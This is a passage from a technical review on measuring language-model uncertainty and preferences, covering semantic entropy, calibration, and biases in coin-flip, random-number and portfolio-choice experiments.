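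A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows when competition between wordings can't change which answer a model ranks first. Suppose a model gives one listed answer 0.50, the next 0.20, and all unlisted strings together 0.10. Even if every unlisted string were a synonym of the second answer, that answer would reach only 0.30. Competition can change the result only if the unlisted probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two answers.

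### Grouping answers by meaning

Nobody can list every string that means "Paris", so adding up their probabilities directly is impractical. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed estimating the total from a sample:

1. Draw several answers to the same question from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
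4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives totals of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

A separate, smaller network makes the comparisons in step 2. It labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the method runs it in both directions. The input has to include the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found the grouping correct for 92.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, whose questions come with a passage to read. They reported that semantic entropy predicted the correctness of answers better than ordinary entropy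 did, and that fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

A small sample can miss less likely answers, however. An answer with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten independent draws about 60 per cent of the time, so a measured entropy of zero doesn't mean the model always gives the same answer. A low temperature also makes such answers harder to detect, and at temperature zero every answer would look certain.

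Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran the best-known test of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They drew ten answers to each question and measured how well the spread predicted a wrong answer. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

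Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy over texts 0.691. The second figure is well above guessing, so the spread of texts does help predict errors, but variation in wording obscures some of the information. Semantic entropy still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. The test counted every kind of wrong answer, so 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations.

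Long answers can also show harmless spread because the same facts appear in a different order. If a model writes a short biography twice, it may mention the person's family first in one version and their job first in the other. Comparing the two sentence by sentence would make the model look unsure of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a program break biographies by GPT-4 into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method found errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

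### When two answers count as the same

The method's result depends on how it groups answers, and the right grouping depends on why someone is asking. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a failure of the method because the difference probably wouldn't matter to the person asking, but it could matter to a lawyer checking a contract.

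Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that comparing answers is the weakest step in all methods of this kind. They tested standard tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment networks gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite mistake. They gave a similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact.

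A splitting error makes a model look uncertain even when all its answers mean the same thing. If a model gives ten correct answers, five short and five long, and the program puts the short and long ones in separate groups, the measured semantic entropy is 0.69 nats instead of zero. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differed in length, so the low score of 0.29 doesn't contradict Kuhn and colleagues' accuracy of over 90 per cent.

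To address this, they trained a new encoder on a language model's own answers. Each training example had two correct answers to a question and one incorrect answer, and training moved the correct pair closer together and the incorrect answer further away. Replacing the old comparison tools with this encoder improved error detection in 120 of 126 settings. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable for capitals but not for a question such as "What is a poodle?", where "a dog" and "a mammal" are both correct. It also never brings two matching wrong answers together, although Hoche and colleagues say the finished encoder groups answers that agree, whether or not they are right.

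### From agreement to knowledge

Semantic entropy ranks answers from less to more doubtful. Calibration is a stricter requirement. On questions where 70 per cent of a model's sampled answers agree, the majority answer should be right 70 per cent of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical questions and two sets of factual ones. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was correct. Base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong.

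No one had trained these models to be calibrated about meanings, but prediction training rewards it indirectly. Suppose that on a set of questions a model gives 70 per cent of its probability to its main answer, and that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the division between the main answer and all others is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.70 - 0.4 \ln 0.30 \approx 0.696$$

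Lowering the main answer's share to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could do this by multiplying the probability of every phrasing of the main answer by 6/7 and that of every other text by 4/3. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume that prediction training makes such improvements whenever they are easy to learn, an assumption that is plausible but not proved.

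The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated about the capital of France whatever its odds between the two phrasings, so good calibration is not evidence that those odds reflect a judgement of quality.

An improvement is easy to learn only if the network has some information, before it produces the first token, about which answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers, right or wrong, from the question alone. Among five base models tested on school mathematics problems, those whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

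Reasoning before answering removes this condition, because a model working through a difficult sum usually can't predict its final answer. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it was only modestly more common than the others. An answer that a model gave 60 per cent of the time could therefore be almost certain to be right, whereas if the same model answered immediately, such an answer would be right about 60 per cent of the time.

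Post-training often made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained with Direct Preference Optimization and was badly miscalibrated. Post-trained models were typically overconfident, as one would expect if training on rewards sharpens the odds between answers. If training squares the odds between two answers that start at 70 to 30, the split becomes about 84 to 16. The leading answer is still right just as often, so its probability no longer matches its accuracy. This doesn't hurt a model that only has to give the best answer, as Wagner and Abend's distinction between tasks implies.

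Most assistants in use today have gone through training of this kind, and many reason at length before they answer. If 84 per cent of an assistant's answers to a question agree, we can't assume that answer has an 84 per cent chance of being right without first testing the assistant on questions with known answers.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) sets out a way to do this. In Dixon's invented medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When someone rewords the prompt without changing its information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The likelier phrase has changed, but the two phrases, which both mean the case is urgent, total 0.60 each time. Dixon then fits a correction by comparing such totals with known probabilities in other cases, rather than treating 0.60 as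 the probability that the case is urgent. The correction might turn 0.60 into 0.51.

Dixon tested the procedure with two models on financial text and on simulations in which the exact probabilities were known. The corrected probabilities were more accurate than the percentages the same models wrote when asked for a number. Paraphrasing the prompt changed them little, but reordering the evidence still affected them. The correction is also specific to the cases used to fit it, so one fitted on financial reports might not work on medical notes.

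The spread of a model's answers can also track how hard a question looks, without revealing anything specific to what the model knows. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On sums generated for the study, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes well, but a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations did equally well without running a model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat a measure of difficulty based on the number of steps in the solution. Only the GSM8K result is good evidence that the spread of answers reveals more than the difficulty of the question.

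### Answers that are wrong every time

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, in which case its semantic entropy is zero. When the *Nature* paper came out, Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes such errors. Among 1,000 questions on which it gives its main answer 99 per cent of the time, that answer should be wrong on about ten. Ten samples on one of those ten questions will all give the same wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time. Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so it can't identify the ones on which the model is confidently wrong.

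*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) helps explain the gap. It argues that Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy without a proper theoretical basis, and derives the measure from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification. Under this derivation, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in a given model's output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and would show up if several models that fit the training data equally well gave different answers. Samples from one model can't reveal such disagreement, and they can vary even when no information is missing, as when someone asks for the name of any French city.

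Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic Energy* that, in some datasets, nearly half of a model's answers were wrong on questions where all its sampled answers had the same meaning. That is the worst case. Their other figures imply error rates of about 44 per cent for one model on a set of Chinese questions and 14 to 25 per cent in the other three tests.

Semantic entropy is zero for every question with complete agreement, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues instead used the average size of the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities. They suggest that larger logits indicate more familiar material. On these questions, their score had an AUROC between 0.589 and 0.667, while semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.5. This is some evidence that logit size weakly reflects familiarity, but even an AUROC of 0.667 means that when a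 right answer is paired with a wrong one, the score ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

A plainer example is Gemma3-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) found that it had almost no semantic entropy on five tests, although it answered only 40 to 65 per cent of the questions correctly. The tests were small, with at most 50 questions each. Mudgal also reports that token entropy was near zero in most of the small models even when their sampled answers varied. This is hard to accept, because when one token has a probability above 0.999, another should be drawn less than once in a thousand times, yet in one example five draws gave the options D, A, B, D and C. The entropy measurement may have missed the step at which the model picked its answer.

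### The four combinations

The table below separates spread across different wordings of the same answer from spread across answers with different meanings. Its examples come from Farquhar and colleagues.

| Wording | Meaning | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Sharp | Asked which country has fado as its national music, a model gives almost the same sentence about Portugal each time. | The model has a stable answer and a stable way of putting it. The answer may be knowledge or a repeated error. |
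| Flat | Sharp | Asked which sector of construction covers refineries and mills, a model names the industrial sector in several different ways. | The answer is stable. The variety of phrasing is no sign of doubt. |
| Sharp | Flat | Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. | The model has a fixed form of answer but no settled fact to put in it. |
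| Flat | Flat | Asked what the protein STARD10 does, a model describes a different function each time, in different words. | The model probably doesn't know, provided that the question has a single right answer. |

The sotorasib case is the easiest to miss. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, 19 of them nearly certain and one split evenly between "C" and "D". The entropy at that token is 0.69 nats, but the average over the answer is only about 0.035 nats per token. The low average hides the uncertainty about the one letter that matters. Grouping answers by meaning reveals it, as long as the comparison tool detects a one-letter difference.

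The average also wrongly suggests ignorance when a model's wording varies but its meaning doesn't, since the model can be unsure at many tokens and still give the same correct answer every time. We can infer little from a peak in the wording alone. If a model always answers "Portugal" in the same sentence, the consistent answer might reflect knowledge, but the consistent wording could come from common usage or post-training. Models can even concentrate probability on one option when all the options are equal by design and there is nothing to know.

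Once a model has answered a question, drawing more samples will show whether the meaning of its answer is stable. If it is, further samples from the same model add little, and the reader needs an outside source to check whether the answer is true.

### Whether the confidence is the model's own

Researchers often describe these numbers as a model's confidence. Philosophers use the word "credence" for a degree of confidence in a proposition, such as being 70 per cent sure that it will rain. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about attributing credences to models. First, when scientists say that a model is 70 per cent confident, they generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model that could be true or false. Second, it is at least plausible that models have credences, though the evidence so far is inconclusive.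 Third, even if models do have credences, the attributions in published research may generally be false, because the techniques used to measure credences may be unreliable.

A technique reliably measures a credence only if a different credence would have produced a different result. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is right when the room is at 20°C, but nobody should trust it. Researchers can try to measure a model's credence by counting agreement between samples, asking for a percentage, or reading the probability of the word "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. If these methods measure a single credence, their results should agree, allowing for noise. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method based on "True" had an AUROC of 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy, so the two can't be ranking answers in the same way.

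A score can predict correct answers better and still be a worse measure of a model's confidence. If a gambler is certain that a slow horse will win, a bookmaker's odds predict the race better than the gambler's certainty, but they are a worse measure of how certain the gambler is. Similarly, adjusting a score until it matches how often answers are right may move it further from any credence the model has. Dixon's correction from 0.60 to 0.51 is a clear example, since the second number depends on data the model never had, and Dixon explicitly makes no claim to reach a model's "true belief".

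How often a model gives an answer may also differ from its credence in that answer. A post-trained model with a credence of 70 per cent in "Paris" might give that answer every time, just as someone guessing the toss of a biased coin might always call the likelier side. If a base model answers "Paris" in 70 per cent of samples, that may instead reflect how often writers give that answer. The frequency of an answer equals a credence only if the model produces answers in proportion to how likely it takes each to be, and samples alone can't establish that.

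*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks a stable underlying belief. The model might instead have stable credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three cities and draw its answers in those proportions. Both accounts predict the same samples. The add-on that Nakkiran and colleagues trained gives some support to the second, because it could sometimes predict the whole distribution of answers from the question alone. But it had to be trained to do this, and extracting information from a network through training doesn't show that the network uses that information as a degree of confidence.

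Behaviour other than answering would be better evidence that a model has a credence. People who are unsure of a capital tend to look it up or refuse to bet on it. If a model's share for "Paris" also predicted when it searched the web and how much it would stake on the answer, and if altering the underlying state changed all of these together, we would have good reason to call it a credence. An interpretationist might be satisfied with the predictions alone. Calibration isn't enough on any of these views, because a table of past rainfall can give well-calibrated forecasts without being confident of rain.

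All of this concerns the total probability of an answer. In the mixed example above, "Paris" has probability 0.40 and "It's Paris" has 0.35. Their total of 0.75 could perhaps be a credence that Paris is the capital. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, and both texts express the same proposition, so 0.40 and 0.35 can't be separate credences.

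## Experiments with options that are equal by design

When a model flips an imaginary fair coin, neither answer is correct and the model has no reason to favour one. If it answers "heads" nine times in ten, the bias must come from another source, such as common usage, post-training or the wording of the request. Researchers have run tests of this kind with coins, dice, random numbers and pairs of identical investments.

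### Coins, dice and marbles

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave heads the higher probability. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, regardless of the stated figure. Post-trained versions matched the stated figure somewhat better, especially when it was 0 or 100 per cent.

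A base model's lean toward heads probably reflects how people write about coins. Some of the tested models split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word was less common in the text used to build their vocabularies. When the prompt listed earlier flips of a biased coin, as few as three flips brought the models' odds much closer to the true ones, although even 100 did not remove the error. A guess about how the text continues would change in this way, but a fixed preference for heads would not.

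*BayesBench* (2026) gives a standard for how far the odds should move. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees *h* heads in *t* flips should put the chance of heads on the next flip at (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*), so three heads in four flips give 4/6, or 67 per cent. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 100.

Assistants asked to flip a coin can favour one side far more strongly than base models do. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 produced heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. People also favour heads, but less strongly. Over 80 per cent of them start a made-up sequence of flips with heads, but they still produce plenty of tails.

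Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, looked at the token probabilities behind such answers. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten tasks, including a coin flip, a die roll and a draw from a pack of cards. They ran each task five times with plain wording and five times with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Both models answered "heads" to the coin flip all ten times, with an average probability of at least 0.998, and both answered "four" to the die roll all ten times.

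The added phrases had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1 gave its die roll an average probability of 0.96 in the plain version and 0.92 when the die was "fair", while the correct figure is 0.17. Asking for a uniformly random playing card lowered the average probability of GPT-4.1's answer from 0.4 to 0.13 but raised DeepSeek's from 0.6 to 0.994. DeepSeek's average probability of 0.3 for its die roll in the plain version is hard to believe, because an outcome with that probability should come up five times out of five only about once in 400 attempts.

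These peaks don't show that the models believe coins are biased. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) found that models answer multiple-choice questions about odds well, but often assign quite different odds when they continue a story about the same events. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was given statistics on the mental health of hospital staff and asked for the chance that a worker called Sam had anxiety. It assigned a probability of 99.96 per cent to the correct answer, which was 11 per cent. In an open conversation based on the same statistics, it wrote that anxiety was the most common condition, then calculated 14.56 per cent for burnout and 10.54 per cent for anxiety.

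A model may put most of its probability on one option because that option is its best guess. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes someone taking a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is about 50 per cent, but gpt-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 per cent. The researchers had told the assistants to match the odds. Without that instruction, the figure could have come from a model giving its best guess.

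Guessing the more likely colour also can't explain the effect of word order. When a prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, gpt-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. When the prompt mentioned white first, the model tended to choose whichever colour had more marbles. Other models differed, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the colour mentioned second.

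Lovering and colleagues also included tasks whose options should be equally likely, such as drawing a random whole number from a short range. The correct entropy averaged 2.27 bits, about the same as an even choice among five numbers. The entropy of gpt-4o was 0.92 bits too low, about the same as an even choice among two or three numbers. Across the open models, the assistants' entropy on this task averaged 1.19 bits lower than their base models'.

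### Favourite numbers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), an assistant was asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 in 97 per cent of cases. When the range was 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of cases. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. Five assistants from other model families most often chose 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 respectively from the larger range.

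People have favourite numbers too. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) describes a study in which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka combined their own survey with three earlier ones. Of the 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9, 28.4 per cent chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka thought people were trying to give an answer that looked spontaneous. They suggested that people reject 0 and 1 as endpoints, and perhaps 5 as the midpoint, and find 7 the "oddest" of the rest because it belongs to no familiar group such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), which compares models' choices with human habits, adds that prime numbers seem more random to people because they are hard to categorise.

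Most earlier studies counted sampled answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability of every number in the range, by adding up its usual spellings and multiplying by the probability that the answer ends there, so that "1" doesn't also count "17". The main measure was the total variation distance from even odds:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|p_n - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make every number equally likely. For the range 1 to 30, it is at most 29/30, or about 0.967.

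Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, and the post-trained version was further from even odds in every pair. The most extreme example is gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google. On the range 1 to 30, its distance from even odds was 0.135 before post-training and 0.966 afterwards. When Ansari started the assistant's reply with "Answer: ", the post-trained version gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places.

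| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of multiples of 10, relative to even odds (leaving out the ends of the range) | 0.92 to 1.12 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Probability of the lowest and highest numbers, relative to an average number between them | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

The sampling settings contributed little to this. At temperature 1, discarding unlikely tokens with top-p sampling at 95 per cent typically added only 0.035 to the distance. The prompts may have contributed more, because the base models were given two worked examples and the assistants were given a plain request.

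Post-training did not give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in five. The assistants instead share something like a rule about which numbers look random, which excludes round numbers and the ends of the range. A request for a random number may therefore work like a question whose best answer is the number that looks most random, and 17 is a good candidate. If so, the peak at 17 is poor evidence that the model likes 17. Ansari doesn't establish where the rule comes from, but typicality bias among raters is one possible cause.

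Sequences of numbers fit the same explanation. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) asked models for ten random numbers at a time. If every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, about three of the ten will usually repeat an earlier number, and only about one sequence in 650 will have no repeats. The base version of Llama 3.1 most often produced three repeats. All its post-trained versions most often produced no repeats, which looks more random but is much less likely to occur by chance.

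### Logits as utilities

Coins and numbers give a model no content to evaluate. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) instead had models choose between investments that could be identical, close in value or far apart. They started from a mathematical result that connects softmax to the economics of choice.

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility $u_i$. The chooser adds random noise to each utility and takes the option with the highest total:

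$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ sets its scale. Option *i* wins if every other option *j* has noise below $\varepsilon_i + (u_i - u_j)/\tau$. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below a value *x* is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the chance that *i* wins is therefore a product of such terms, one for each rival. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ and substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ leaves a simple integral:

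$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/*K* by $e^{u_i/\tau}$ gives softmax with temperature τ. The logits correspond to the utilities, and the temperature corresponds to the noise scale. This random utility model is therefore the same as the Gumbel-Max method of sampling.

The economist Daniel McFadden introduced this model of choice in the 1970s. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but researchers can read the logits of an open-weight language model directly, because anyone can download its parameters. Buchanan and Foster see this direct access as a great advantage for measuring preferences.

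The identity is not evidence of preference, because it holds for anything that uses softmax, wherever the scores come from. A spam filter that gives an email a 60 per cent chance of being spam also has a "utility" for "spam" that is 0.405 higher than for "not spam".

The claim about preference depends on a further assumption. Buchanan and Foster suppose that the logit of a label such as "A" rises with the value $V_i$ of the option it stands for:

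$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

The multiplier κ converts value into logits and is the same for every prompt. The term ζ can vary between prompts but is the same for every label within a prompt, so it cancels out when those labels are compared. This assumption could be false, so experiments can test it. Buchanan and Foster say that the tests don't follow automatically from how the models are built.

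Only comparisons between prompts are informative, because within a single prompt softmax guarantees a consistent ranking and the odds between two options can't depend on the other options.

### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that were publicly available in June 2026 and could answer without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and asked the model to reply "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. For example, A might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and B a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. They read the logits of the seven open-weight models and estimated the odds for the other five, mostly from repeated answers at temperature 1.

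The reflexivity test offered a choice between two identical portfolios. A chooser that responds only to content should give "A" and "B" equal odds. The score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{|P(A)-P(B)|}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

It is 1 for even odds and 0 when one label gets everything. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a 60–40 split.

The irrelevant-alternatives test added a third portfolio, C, that was worse than A and B in both return and risk. Nobody should want C, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing A over B. If *D* is the change in the log-odds of A over B, the score is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three.

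Another test checked whether choices were transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C in separate prompts also chose A over C. The table gives the scores for all twelve models, along with κ and a measure of risk aversion, β, which the researchers estimated from other pairs of portfolios.

| Model | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Transitivity | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
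| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.957 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.994 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
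| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

All twelve models also had perfect scores on dominance, meaning that when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, they always gave it the higher probability. Transitivity was nearly perfect except for Claude 4.5 Haiku. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its own table shows 0.857 for that model.)

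Reflexivity was usually close to zero. Given two descriptions of the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one label. Anyone who saw only those odds would have inferred a strong preference, even though the two options have the same value by construction.

The irrelevant-alternatives scores are harder to compare between models. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and the small Llama model's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. But Gemma 4 also has a much larger κ, so each unit of value produces a larger logit gap. Dividing each change in log-odds by κ converts it to units of value, each worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. The shift is then about 2 points for Gemma 4 and about 4 for Llama. This calculation is rough because the scores are averages, but it suggests that Llama does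 well on this test partly because its odds respond weakly to everything.

### Separating position from content

The order of the options also affects models' scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Mondal and colleagues cite research in which reordering the answers changed scores by ten percentage points or more, and other research in which changing how the answers were numbered had a similar effect.

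Swapping the order of the options lets researchers separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Suppose a model has to choose between two captions, one with "sofa" and one with "couch", and the label "A" always comes first.

| Caption A | Caption B | Model answers "A" | Log-odds of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | couch | 80% | 1.386 |
| couch | sofa | 64% | 0.575 |

The model favours "A" in both orders, so it chooses "sofa" when that caption comes first and "couch" when that one does. If the effects of position and content add up, the log-odds of "A" equal position plus content in the top row and position minus content in the bottom row. Half the difference between the rows gives the effect of content, and half their sum gives the effect of position:

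$$\text{content} = \frac{1.386-0.575}{2} \approx 0.405 \qquad \text{position} = \frac{1.386+0.575}{2} \approx 0.981$$

The content effect is the 60–40 lean towards "sofa". The position effect is more than twice as large and on its own would give "A" odds of about 2.7 to 1. At temperature zero, the model would always choose the first caption, so its choices would not show the lean towards "sofa". If the content effect were larger than the position effect of 0.981, the model would choose the better caption in both orders.

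Buchanan and Foster used the same calculation to remove position effects before they scored dominance, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also counted how often each open-weight model chose the same position in both orders. In those cases, layout alone determined which portfolio the model chose.

| Pairs of portfolios | Average content effect (log-odds) | Position decided the choice |
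|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return and a higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal in value according to the fitted formula | 1.8 | 42% |

Position never decided the choice in the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 42 per cent of the comparisons in which the two were about equal in value, ranging from 27 per cent for Gemma 2 to 59 per cent for the larger Llama model. The paper's main text says that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence. The 14 per cent in the middle row contradicts this, because those portfolios differed in both return and risk.

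The position effect also changes with the options on offer. For Qwen 3 (8B), it averaged +0.30 (favouring the first option) in one set of menus and −0.97 (favouring the second) in a random set. An experimenter therefore needs to swap the order of the options in each pair, since a correction estimated on one set of questions could increase the bias in another. Swapping the options leaves "A" in first place, so it can't distinguish a bias towards the letter from a bias towards the position. That requires changing the labels as well. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

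The position effect grew in four models when they were told to explain their thinking before answering. For the small Llama model, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1. For Qwen 3 (8B), it grew and reversed direction, from +0.30 to −1.14. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify a choice that the layout had already favoured.

### The case for calling risk attitudes preferences

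Despite these failures, Buchanan and Foster argue that the models have stable and measurable attitudes to risk. To estimate them, they assume that a portfolio's value is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A positive β means that the model avoids risk, and all twelve models had one. The estimates varied by a factor of nearly four, so two assistants could make quite different investments for the same client.

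Part of their argument is that when one portfolio offers more return and the other less risk, neither answer is correct, so only a preference can decide between them. Models also rarely contradict themselves across separate prompts, and for the open-weight models, the formula accounts for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the position-corrected log-odds.

They also trained the small Llama model to follow the formula with a β they chose. On new pairs of portfolios, their method recovered a β of 0.00456 when they had set it to 0.0045, and 0.000087 when they had set it to 0.0001. They take this as evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to.

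They claim to measure a default attitude, the one a model applies when it answers in a single token and the instructions leave the trade-off open. On the revealed-preference view, this is a good case of a preference, much better than a lean towards heads. The choices depend systematically on return and risk, and a habit of answering "A" can't produce that pattern once the order of the options is swapped.

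Other accounts of preference require more. A model's trade-off between risk and return could come from predicting what investors or financial advisers usually say, rather than from a preference, and much financial writing recommends caution. The dominance test doesn't rule this out, because any model that can identify the better portfolio would pass it. The training experiment shows that the method can recover a rule trained into a model, whether or not following that rule amounts to having a preference. Training also raised the reflexivity score from 0.836 to about 0.99, because the training objective penalised position effects directly. Passing the reflexivity test is therefore less informative, since a model can be trained to do it.

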